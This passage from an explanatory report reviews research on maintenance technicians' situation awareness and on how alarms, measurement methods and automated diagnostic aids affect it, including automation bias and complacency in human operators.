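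### Evidence that people know more than they can say

In a laboratory study by Gardner and colleagues (2010), as the Luleå researchers summarise it, participants diagnosed faults better than their questionnaire answers suggested they could. They apparently understood the faults but could not articulate that understanding. The questionnaire may instead have missed knowledge they could state because it asked about something else, and this simpler explanation needs to be ruled out. Of the studies, this is the closest to a technician's diagnostic work, although a laboratory task leaves out the noise, heat and history of a real machine.

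Drivers show a similar gap. Gugliotta and colleagues (2017) showed them video clips that ended just as a hazard developed. The drivers were better at saying what they would do than at saying what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. However, choosing to brake may be easier than describing a hazard, because braking is the right response to many hazards.

A dynamic positioning system controls a ship's thrusters to hold it in place against wind and waves, for instance beside an oil platform. For *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014) interviewed 13 operators about 24 incidents from their work in which routine operation suddenly turned critical. The operators had an average of 13 years' experience with the system, and they prevented an accident every time.

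In 10 incidents the operator had identified the event that started the problem, such as a power fault or a change in the weather. In 9 others the operator realised there was a problem without knowing what had started it. In the remaining 5 the operator had done neither before the incident began. Øvergård and colleagues took this as a sign that people can comprehend a situation without first perceiving its elements, contrary to a strict reading of Endsley's three levels.

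That conclusion depends on counting the starting event as something to perceive. An operator who sees the ship drift off position has perceived an abnormality, even without knowing the cause, just as a technician can hear crackling without knowing that the tank is low. Øvergård and colleagues allow for this. Endsley does not treat the levels as a fixed sequence, and says that a person's general understanding can guide the search for missing details.

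The operators did not foresee much either. They did not expect 19 of the 24 incidents, although the Luleå researchers cite the 24 as cases where operators predicted trouble despite rarely being certain of the cues. The operators recovered from 18 incidents by following a set procedure, from 3 by finding a more efficient way within the procedures, and from 3 by deliberately breaking them. Someone who understands little can recover by following a good procedure, so successful recovery is weak evidence of hidden understanding. The study also included only incidents that ended well, and relied on what people remembered.

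The ship incidents apply to maintenance mainly when the aim is to protect a machine. A technician who senses that something is wrong with the pump can stop it without knowing the cause, much as a ship's operator can withdraw from a platform. But to repair the pump, someone must find the cause before choosing which part to replace.

Lo, Sehic and colleagues (2016), in *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?*, looked for implicit awareness in train traffic controllers, who direct trains across a network. They used a standard test of awareness, stopping a simulation and asking the controllers questions about it. The scores were fairly low. According to the Luleå researchers, they also correlated inconsistently with how well these experts handled unplanned train stoppages, and controllers seemed to understand situations whose details they could not fully report. Lo and colleagues interpret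 the low scores as a sign of implicit awareness, but the scores could also mean that the test asked for details a competent controller does not need to remember.

The best evidence on implicit knowledge in maintenance is about its failures. In *Judgemental errors in aviation maintenance*, Illankoon and Tretten (2019) examined the investigation reports on six accidents and traced each to biased judgement by maintenance staff. One bias was theory-induced blindness, in which people who have accepted an explanation stop seeing what contradicts it. Another was substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one that matters. A technician might ask "Does this look like the last one?" instead of "Is this safe to fly?" The study selected accidents that involved errors of judgement, so it shows how rules of thumb can fail in maintenance but not how often they succeed.

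### Do intelligent maintenance systems weaken these strategies?

Illankoon's thesis, *Soft Issues of Industry 4.0*, reduces the accounts to five strategies for maintaining situation awareness: explicit knowledge, sense-making, recognition-primed decisions, skilled intuition and heuristics. It argues that intelligent maintenance systems will make most of them harder to use.

This claim rests on a literature study and two qualitative case studies, one in a manufacturing company where staff needed to restart production quickly, the other in aviation, where safety came first. The case studies helped produce the project's list of seven requirements. The claim about awareness is still a forecast backed by argument, since showing that a system reduced anyone's awareness would require comparing technicians with and without it, or before and after its arrival.

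The argument holds better for some strategies than for others. Technicians who no longer walk to the pump each week have less experience on which to base intuition, and without clues such as the 48 Hz peak, they have less information for sense-making. Recognition declines more slowly. If software handles the ordinary faults, technicians see fewer typical cases from which to learn the patterns.

Explicit knowledge could improve, however, because six weeks of temperature and vibration trends on a screen let a technician state facts about the pump that weekly visits would not have revealed. Heuristics might not become harder to use either, since "the software is usually right" is a convenient rule of thumb.

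Interviews with aircraft mechanics give the claim some independent support. For *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) held workshops with 43 maintenance instructors and interviewed 12 licensed mechanics. Six had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the more automated NH-90, and six mostly from the Boeing 737 to the 787. The mechanics said that work on the older aircraft involved many removals and installations, while computer tests and resets in the cockpit solved most problems on the newer ones. The older systems had given them parameters, but the newer ones often gave results or recommendations. They could not always tell which data a result was based on, or how a proposed repair related to the original problem.

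The instructors worried that mechanics were losing their troubleshooting skills and "technical feeling", and never gaining hands-on experience. The mechanics were more positive and felt that the automation supported them well. They also said that the physical work of mechanical repairs had hardly changed, which suggests that mechanics still have some direct contact with the machine.

NLR did not test anyone's skill or awareness. The airline and the defence organisation had reorganised the work when the new aircraft arrived, so the mechanics were describing both changes. All 12 had experience of older aircraft. A mechanic who has only worked on a 787 might know the machine differently and not notice what was missing.

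### Five ways to measure awareness

Researchers need measures to get beyond such reports. The best known is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988 and Lo and colleagues used with the train controllers. While participants work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment they cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions at each of Endsley's levels. For the pump, these might be "What is the bearing temperature?", "What is causing the vibration?" and "Will the bearing last until Thursday?" The score is the percentage of answers that match the state of the simulation.

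One advantage of the technique is that it checks answers against facts instead of relying on participants' opinions of themselves. But it tests only what they can recall and put into words. A technician who knows that the temperature is on the second screen, and looks there whenever it matters, may not recall the number. The researcher also has to decide in advance what is worth knowing. Endsley accepts, as a practical compromise, that the technique measures separate elements but not how people connect them, because those connections lie in mental models that people find hard to describe.

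Freezing is also awkward in maintenance. An experimenter can pause a simulated control room, but a real pump keeps turning and cooling, and a repair may last several hours and include trips to the storeroom. Researchers using the technique therefore tend to need a simulation, which may omit the smells and vibrations that technicians learn from.

Real-time probes leave the task running and the screens visible. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks a question during the work and times the answer. A fast, correct answer suggests that the participant either knew it or knew exactly where to look. Participants don't have to answer from memory, but the question interrupts their work and can draw their attention to what it asks about. For example, a technician who had not thought about the bearing will look at it when asked whether it is getting hotter.

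The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks participants to rate themselves. In the short version they give three ratings from 1 to 7: how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had available (S) and how well they understood the situation (U). The score is

SART = U − (D − S)

Suppose a technician using the readings aid rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 6. The score is 5 − (6 − 6) = 5. The recommendation aid makes the work easier, so with it the same technician rates demand at 2, supply at 4 and understanding again at 5. The score rises to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7, although understanding has not changed. This is a serious weakness when researchers compare levels of automation, because automation often makes work easier. Participants also cannot take into account what they failed to notice.

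Eye tracking records where people look, for how long and in what order. It requires no questions and need not interrupt the work. It can show, for example, that a technician never looked at the vibration trend before accepting a diagnosis. But a person can look at a reading without taking it in, and eye tracking doesn't record what the technician hears, smells or feels when touching the housing.

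The remaining approach is to create a fault and record whether participants notice it, how long they take, whether they name the right cause and whether they fix it. People can succeed using knowledge they cannot state, so this is the only one of the five approaches that fully captures implicit knowledge. The results also reflect good procedures and luck, as the ship incidents illustrate. Endsley has long argued that performance depends on more than awareness. A technician may understand a fault perfectly but lack the strength or the spare part to repair it.

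Two technicians in a simulator might respond differently when a pump's sound changes before any reading on the screen does. One might hear the change and stop the pump in time but be unable to say what was different. The other might watch the screen and be able to recite every value, yet let the pump run until it fails.

| Measure | The technician who listens | The technician who watches the screen |
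|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Low: cannot recall the readings or explain the problem | High, if the questions are about the readings |
| Real-time probes | Slow answers | Fast, correct answers |
| SART | Perhaps low: knows that something is unexplained | High: everything seems clear |
| Eye tracking | Few looks at the screen, which could pass for inattention | Regular looks at every reading |
| Fault handling | Good: stops the pump in time | Poor: misses the fault |

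The technician who missed the fault could do better on four of the measures. Adding a question about the sound would make the result fairer, but the researcher would first have to know that the sound mattered.

Using several measures on the same people helps expose such gaps. In *Situation Awareness as a Predictor of Performance*, a US Federal Aviation Administration study, air traffic control instructors handled simulated traffic while researchers applied SAGAT, SPAM and SART. The researchers also recorded whether the instructors detected errors built into the scenarios. A maintenance experiment could do the same with a wrongly labelled part or a loose sensor cable. If technicians caught the errors but answered the questions badly, that would be better evidence of implicit knowledge than low scores alone.

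When a study of automation reports lower awareness, the meaning of that result depends on how awareness was measured. A drop in SAGAT scores means that people could report less about the situation. A study would have to test separately whether they would also handle a fault worse.

### Awareness in a person or in a system

All five measures assess one person at a time. Salmon notes in *Distributed Situation Awareness* that most models and measures of awareness focus on individuals and give much less attention to teams. Yet maintenance involves operators, technicians, planners and software, and one of them often has information that another needs.

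Neville Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. On their account, each part of the system holds some of the knowledge a task requires, and no single person needs all of it. That knowledge has to reach the right place at the right time, through exchanges they call transactions. A transaction can be a conversation or an operator reading a pump's pressure from a gauge.

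Salmon, Stanton and colleagues used the idea to analyse the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330, and described four ways transactions had failed. Some never took place, such as a discussion of the risk that ice crystals would disrupt the speed measurements. Some carried wrong information, as when the cockpit displays showed false airspeeds. Others were incomplete, and still others were misunderstood, as when the crew misinterpreted the stall warning. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness to the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft rather than to any one pilot.

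Endsley objects that a display or a report cannot be aware of anything. Information does not help if the person who needs it does not know it, and many accidents happen for that reason. She also argues that the distributed approach overlooks much of what people learn by watching and listening, without talking to each other. Stanton and colleagues reply that researchers may study awareness in a mind, in the world or in the interaction between them, as long as they state which of these they are studying.

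Before the North Sea helicopter accident, an engineer downloaded the vibration data but missed the readings above the limit. On Stanton's account, the knowledge was in the system and a transaction failed, while on Endsley's the engineer lacked comprehension. The two accounts agree on the facts but suggest different questions to an investigator. A good investigation would follow Stanton in asking how the software passes on such a reading and who else should see it, and Endsley in asking what the engineer looked at and understood.

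The dispute is partly about the word "awareness" and partly about the practical question of whether a system can work well when nobody in it understands the situation. It can for routine work, as when the shutdown aid stops the pump at night. Problems arise afterwards, when the technician needs knowledge that only the software's records contain. The Luleå researchers take a similar middle position, that equipment can hold and process information but people must realise what is happening when they need to intervene. Their distributed collaborative awareness model, a design proposal, draws on Stanton's theory and adds implicit knowledge.

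Ships respond slowly, so people who monitor vessel traffic must predict far ahead. *Situation awareness and maritime traffic* (2014) argues that for them, being in control and having awareness are inseparable. If the same is true of machines, a technician who can no longer turn a pump's valve to check whether a crackling noise stops has lost part of their ability to understand the pump, even if the screen shows every reading.

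The distributed approach also misses some of what technicians know. Researchers map who passed what information to whom, often as a network, which can reveal that a night shift never told the day shift about a noise. But the map would not show what a technician learns by walking past a pump and hearing nothing unusual, because no message is sent or received.

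## Automated sensing and alarms

When technicians monitor the cooling-water pump through sensors instead of walking past it, how much they can still notice depends largely on what the software does with the readings before anyone sees them.

### From raw readings to alarms only

On the Monday when the pump's vibration reached 4.9 millimetres per second, an aid could have presented the situation in any of five ways.

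| What the aid presents | The pump on Monday | What the technician can still notice unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Thousands of unsorted values from every machine in the plant | In principle, anything the sensors measured; in practice, very little |
| Organised readings | Six weeks of vibration and temperature on one page, with the spectrum | Slow trends, odd combinations, both peaks in the spectrum, a gap where a sensor stopped |
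| Highlighting | The same page, with the 86 Hz peak in red | The same things, though the unmarked peak at 48 Hz is easy to pass over |
| Filtering | Only the high vibration and the 86 Hz peak | Changes in the readings that remain |
| Alarms only | "High vibration", or a blank screen | Nothing about the pump before the alarm, except by going there |

Organising the readings makes it easier to spot slow changes that are hard to see in a column of numbers. Highlighting also keeps all the readings, but it affects where people look. The nearest evidence comes from radiology, where software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments in which participants missed far fewer tumours when the tumours were marked. Wrong marks led them to report more tumours that did not exist, and the results suggested that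 they relied too much on the marks. A technician may respond to a peak highlighted in red in the same way but, unlike someone reading an X-ray, can take a second look at the pump from another angle.

Filtering removes some readings from the screen, so the technician can no longer check whether the software has kept the ones that matter. If the software shows only alarms, a blank screen could mean a healthy pump, a fault still below the alarm limit, or a dead sensor.

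### Why an alarm draws looks away from readings

The SEEV model predicts where people look when several displays compete for their attention. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Christopher Wickens, a co-author of the 2000 framework, helped to develop it. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula as:

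P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an area of interest, such as a screen. S is the salience of an event there, such as a flashing light. EF is the effort of moving attention to the area, EX is how often the information there changes, and V is how much that information matters to the person's tasks. The lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property affects the person.

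Gore and colleagues built the model into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates people at work. The software calculates effort as the angle from the current point of gaze to a given area, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. Users rate expectancy and value as none, low, moderate or high, which the software converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 and 1. Salience runs from 1 for a subtle change to 4 for flashing.

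Suppose a technician is planning next week's jobs at a desk, with the pump's readings on a screen 45 degrees to one side and an alarm panel 15 degrees away. The readings change moderately often, while alarms are rare. Before the plant installed the alarm, the readings were the only sign of a fault at the desk, so their value was high. Now that the alarm has proved reliable, the readings' value is low. The scores below use invented ratings, with all the weights set to 1.

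| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, before the alarm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.666 | 1 | 1.166 |
| Readings, with a reliable alarm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.499 |
| Alarm panel, silent | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 | 1.166 |
| Alarm panel, flashing | 4 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 | 5.166 |

Some of these scores exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, but they can still be used to compare areas. The readings' score falls by more than half, and the silent panel ends up with the score the readings had before. When the panel flashes, it scores far higher than anything else on the desk.

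The drop in the readings' value from 1 to 0.333 is an assumption about the technician, not a result of the formula. It is plausible, and looking at the readings less is reasonable while the alarm works. But the technician is worse off when the alarm does not detect a fault.

Expectancy also helps explain why people miss slow faults. Gore and colleagues treat a steady rate of change as providing no new information, so a pilot has little reason to keep checking an altimeter during a controlled descent. Similarly, a technician has little reason to keep checking a bearing that warms by 2 °C every week. An alarm or a trend line catches this kind of change better than occasional glances do.

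The evidence for the model comes mostly from studies of pilots. Wickens, Goh and colleagues fitted an earlier version, based on expected value, to the eye movements of 12 instrument-rated pilots in a flight simulator, and it accounted for 94% of the variance in their scanning. But pilots have to scan their displays constantly, while a technician may have no reason to open the pump's page all day. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) extended the model to predict when people fail to notice something, and tested it against 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events. They note that many aircraft accidents resulted partly from failures to notice inconspicuous events outside the centre of vision. The model covers only sight, so it can't predict whether a technician will notice the crackle of a cavitating pump.

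### Setting the alarm limit

Suppose 100 pumps run for ten days, making 1,000 machine-days, and 10 of those machine-days have a fault. The aid raises an alarm on 95% of the faulty machine-days and on 5% of the healthy ones (its false-alarm rate).

True alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

In this invented example, about five alarms in six are false, even though the aid seems accurate, because healthy days outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1 and a small percentage of them still produces many alarms. A buyer who reads "5% false alarms" in a brochure could easily expect 95% of the alarms to be real. Löwenmark and colleagues report a similar figure for the process industry, where fewer than 20% of alarms are informative.

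Lowering the vibration limit catches weaker faults but also causes more false alarms from harmless variation in healthy pumps. The table assumes that readings from healthy and faulty pumps each follow a bell curve, with the same spread and a fixed distance between the two curves, so that only the limit changes.

| Limit | Faulty days detected | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Missed faulty days | Share of alarms that are real |
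|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 16.8% | 9.9 | 166 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 16% |
| High | 80% | 0.7% | 8 | 7.1 | 2 | 53% |

The best limit depends on how much time each kind of error takes up. If a false alarm takes one hour to check and a missed fault stops production for 100 hours, the low limit loses 176 hours in total, the middle one about 100 and the high one 207. If a missed fault stops production for 1,000 hours, the low limit loses the least time. Designers of safety systems usually choose a low limit for this reason. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and attributes the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces to it.

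Warning people earlier also increases false alarms. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (2026), a study of drivers, points out that an early alert becomes a false alarm if the danger disappears in the extra time. Bearing damage does not disappear, but a warning three weeks ahead may be based on a brief rise in vibration caused by a heavier load. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the plant needs readings that separate healthy pumps from faulty ones more clearly, for example by measuring temperature as well as vibration.

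### Compliance and reliance

These cost estimates assume that someone checks every alarm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* explains that the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer described what people actually do by distinguishing compliance, the response to an alarm, from reliance, the response to its silence. A technician who goes to the pump because an alarm sounds is complying, while one who stays at the desk because there is no alarm is relying on the aid. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, these terms are useful partly because researchers can observe both behaviours without guessing how much a person trusts the system.

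Ideally, compliance would depend on how often alarms are real, and reliance on how often the machine is healthy when no alarm sounds. In the example with the middle limit, only 16% of alarms are real, but the pump is healthy on 99.95% of days without an alarm. The technician should therefore doubt each alarm and feel comfortable when there is none. An alarm still easily justifies a five-minute visit to the pump, because it raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 16%.

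Repeated false alarms can weaken this judgement. If alarms are independent, there is a 42% chance that the next five are all false. But in a real plant, a loose cable can cause five false alarms in one morning. A technician who has visited five healthy pumps may finish another job before checking the sixth, which may be the one with a failing bearing. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which people respond to alarms more slowly or stop responding.

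An aid with a low alarm limit detects more faults than one with a high limit, but this benefit can be lost if technicians ignore alarms. Suppose the low limit produces so many false alarms that technicians check only half of all alarms, chosen at random. They then catch about 5 of 10 faulty days. With the high limit, technicians who check every alarm catch 8.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In an experiment they published in 2007, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. People who have seen many false alarms seem to distrust the whole system, even when no alarm sounds. Other experiments found that misses also reduced compliance slightly, so the two responses are only partly independent.

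Eye movements measure reliance more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the gaze of people who flew a simulated drone and searched the ground for targets while an aid monitored the drone's systems. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these imperfect aids erred towards false alerts and the other towards misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction. In other drone experiments, people handled system failures less well when the aid gave false alarms. When it missed failures, they did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they kept checking the gauges themselves. A technician who knows that an aid misses faults might therefore stay aware of the machine but do other work less well.

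Some studies of drivers do not fit this pattern. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026), participants watched road scenes with warning sounds that sometimes missed a hazard or played when there was none. They ignored the sounds at both the higher and the lower reliability. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied equally often despite different false-alarm rates. People who can see the road may not need the warning. A technician at a desk cannot see the bearing, so the driving results probably apply better to technicians who are already standing at the machine.

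### What happens when people know an aid's bias

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) changed an aid's balance between misses and false alarms while keeping its overall accuracy constant. They recruited 70 adults with an average age of 20 from a Canadian university community. The participants decided whether each sonar image of the seafloor contained a mine. In two of the blocks, the aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

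The aid was right on 83% of images in both blocks. At one setting, it raised 6 false alarms on 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. Half the participants knew which setting was in use.

Participants who did not know the aid's setting reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. This is the opposite of crying wolf, probably because they never learned whether their answers were correct and so could not tell which alarms were false. Technicians usually find out whether an alarm was false when they inspect the pump. Participants who knew the setting kept to much the same standard throughout and reported more trust in the aid. Telling technicians how an alarm limit is set could similarly help them respond consistently, though this experiment tested students for a single session.

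The aid did not improve overall accuracy. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. They were also significantly worse at telling mines from other objects with the false-alarm-prone setting than without the aid.

Half the images contained a mine, so most alarms were real (87% at one setting and 79% at the other). If the same aid monitored pumps that have a fault on one day in a hundred, those figures would fall to about 6% and 4%. The study is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when nearly every alarm is false.

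### Prioritised alarms in a simulated chemical plant

When many alarms sound at once, operators also have to choose which to deal with first. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested whether colour helps, using a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. They divided 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. The relevant comparison is between two groups that used paper procedures. One saw every alarm in white, while the other saw low-, medium- and high-priority alarms in yellow, orange and red.

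Each participant handled three faults. A pressure controller failed in the first scenario and a nitrogen supply in the second. In the third, a temperature controller failed and set off a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until the eighteenth minute.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the simulator logs of 87 participants, 22 of them in the white-alarm group and 23 in the colour group. Error rates in these two groups did not differ in the first two scenarios. During the alarm flood, the colour group made fewer errors (p = 0.034): fewer participants let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. They also kept the temperature under control for longer (p = 0.002). The paper calls this measure "response time", but here a longer time is better.

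These results favour priorities when there are many alarms, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The researchers compared the two groups on about 30 measures, so one or two differences could easily have arisen by chance. The paper also reports better "accuracy" for the white-alarm group in the flood, but it defines accuracy as a squared error, so it is unclear which group's settings were closer to the recommended value.

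The colour group acknowledged more alarms in the flood. This is hard to interpret because an operator may acknowledge an alarm after understanding it or simply to clear it. Amazu and colleagues treat the result as better alarm management, but elsewhere in the paper they suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign of failing to recognise the critical one.

Participants noticed the difference. On a five-point scale, the white-alarm group rated the help they received in telling priorities apart during the flood at 2.19, while the colour group rated it at 4.14. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that people without alarm priorities chose alarms by trial and error, and some followed the wrong procedure before finding the right one. They also write that this group opened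 more plant displays and acknowledged more alarms. The logs are better evidence on both points, and they show no significant difference in displays opened and, in the first and third scenarios, more acknowledgements in the colour group.

Colour did not completely solve the problem. During the alarm flood, a supervisor advised participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but nobody in any group managed to. Experienced operators might do better. A technician reading the weekend's alarms on Monday morning has more time, and colour could still help them decide which machine to visit first.

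### When hiding information helps

The coloured display left all the alarms on the screen, so the experiment tested highlighting. Filtering removes some alarms, and whether it helps depends on which ones. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency that does not occur, from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they are triggered regardless of context. The paper lists three common causes of nuisance alarms: closely connected equipment, small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety. It examines eye tracking as a way to reduce these alarms. Simpler filters can also deal with each cause.

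If the cooling-water pump stops, a dozen alarms for low flow, low pressure and high temperatures elsewhere in the plant may go off within a minute. Software can group these under "pump stopped", which makes the main event easier to see, but it should keep the order and times of the alarms. If the low-pressure alarm at the inlet came before the stop, the pump may have stopped because the supply tank ran empty.

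If the vibration limit is 4.5 and the reading drifts between 4.4 and 4.6, the alarm will keep starting and stopping. The software can prevent this by holding the alarm until vibration falls below 4.2, so the technician gets one alarm instead of twenty. A reminder that the pump is due for grease is not an emergency and can go on the list of planned jobs.

In all three cases, the technician either can infer most of the hidden information from what remains on the screen or does not need it yet. This kind of filtering probably improves awareness because it leaves more time for the readings that matter, although none of these experiments tested it on technicians. It works less well for faults that nobody foresaw. If the pump's shafts have been misaligned since installation, the 48 Hz peak has always been there, and software that learned the normal range from this pump's history will hide the peak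 as normal, so the technician will see only the worn bearing.

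## Automated diagnosis, prediction and recommendations

A technician can still work out that the pump's shafts are misaligned if the 48 Hz peak stays on the screen. But if an aid automates the analysis or the choice of repair, the technician can finish the job without looking at any readings.

### A claim about the pump or an instruction

An aid can present its analysis as a trend, a list of possible causes or an estimate of remaining life. All three are claims about the pump, so the technician can check them against it. Suppose the aid estimates on Monday that the bearing has three weeks left, because vibration is 4.9 millimetres per second and the plant stops its pumps at 7.0. If vibration rises steadily, it should reach 5.6 by the following Monday. A single reading of 6.3 that day would show the technician that vibration is rising twice as fast as the estimate implied.

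A ranked list of causes also gives the technician something to look for. If it shows outer-ring wear at 70%, misalignment at 20% and a loose mounting at 10%, a technician who knows the typical signs will look for peaks at 86 Hz, 48 Hz and many multiples of the shaft speed, respectively. But the list can mislead, because percentages that add up to 100 make the causes look like alternatives, when on this pump the misalignment is causing the wear.

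A recommendation such as "Replace the bearing at Thursday's stop" specifies a task for the technician but includes no expected reading to compare with the pump. The technician can order the bearing and book the job from a desk, whereas checking the advice means redoing the analysis behind it. The technician therefore has less reason to look at the pump's signals.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on ice that forms on an aircraft in flight. One aid only showed pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, while the other also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, especially if it recommended a response. Many of these pilots followed the aid even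 though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in simulated command-and-control decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific option. Both experiments involved time pressure, whereas a technician who reads on Monday about a repair planned for Thursday has three days to visit the pump.

### Complacency and automation bias

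Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means following a decision aid's advice without adequately checking it against other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, such as replacing a sound part because the aid named it, or an error of omission, such as missing a fault because the aid did not report it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues divide the terms differently in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, linking automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

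*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap because attention plays a central role in both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A technician with several jobs to finish is therefore more likely to accept an automated diagnosis without checking it. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

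Manzey and colleagues describe how the habit might grow. Each correct diagnosis increases trust, so the person checks a little less. If the aid is reliable, nothing bad happens, which makes it easier to check even less next time. Discovering a wrong diagnosis does the opposite, and they expected one such failure to have a much stronger effect than one success.

Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a diagnosis, and a wrong one leads to four hours of needless work. If the aid is wrong once in 20 times, a check that always catches the error saves an average of 12 minutes, which is more than it takes. If the aid is wrong once in 50 times, the check saves less than 5 minutes, so skipping it takes less time on average. This leaves out anything else the technician might notice at the pump, such as a leaking seal. Researchers who want to call someone complacent therefore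 need to define in advance how much checking is enough.

People can also go wrong in different ways when the evidence contradicts an aid. If the aid diagnoses a worn bearing when the real cause is a loose mounting, one technician may never open the vibration spectrum. Another may open it, see that the 86 Hz peak is missing and trust the diagnosis anyway. A newcomer may open it and not know that a peak should be there. All three replace a sound bearing. Reminders or more time might help the technician who did not look, and a record of the aid's past mistakes might help the one who discounted the evidence, but the newcomer needs to learn about vibration.

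### Faults in a simulated space capsule

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people check less when an aid does more of the work. Their 56 participants, engineering students with an average age of 24, supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in range until a part failed. Any of nine faults could occur, including blocked, leaking and stuck valves and defective sensors.

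When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and the participant had to identify the cause and send the matching repair order. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the participant had to control the affected part of the system by hand. After a wrong order, the warning light stayed red. Throughout, participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

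Each important reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the computer could log exactly what each person had checked. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. Most faults needed two to four. The hardest faults also required participants to change something in the system and watch the response, as a technician does when partly closing a pump's valve to test for cavitation.

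After a session of training and a test that everyone passed, the participants worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults. All of them worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, one group of 14 continued without help and the others had an aid:

- The diagnosis group saw the name of the fault.
- The advice group also saw a list of the necessary actions, which they carried out themselves.
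- The action group saw the same diagnosis and list, and the aid carried out everything once they confirmed it. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The researchers told everyone who had an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before starting a repair. The aid correctly diagnosed all 18 regular faults, but it misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block.

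| | No aid | Diagnosis | Advice | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses of the regular faults, blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average time to the correct repair order | Longer | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range | Longer | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Participants who got the extra fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

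The aids helped when their diagnoses were correct. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, so the action group's lead of more than seven seconds came from accepting it sooner. That group also reported the largest drop in workload.

### How much participants checked

Participants with an aid opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no decline over the two hours. But they gradually stopped opening readings that were relevant but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this efficient, and in their simulation it was, because each fault had known symptoms. On a real machine, the extra readings can reveal a further problem, such as the pump's misalignment.

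Participants checked somewhat less when checking took more effort, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the easiest diagnoses and 91.1% for the hardest. For the hardest, the action group completed significantly fewer steps than the other groups, mostly because they looked at the readings but skipped the test changes to the system. Many maintenance checks are more like those test changes than like a mouse click, since they involve a walk to the machine, a tool or a short stop. Technicians might skip more than the students did, although the experiment does not show how much more.

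### When the diagnosis was wrong

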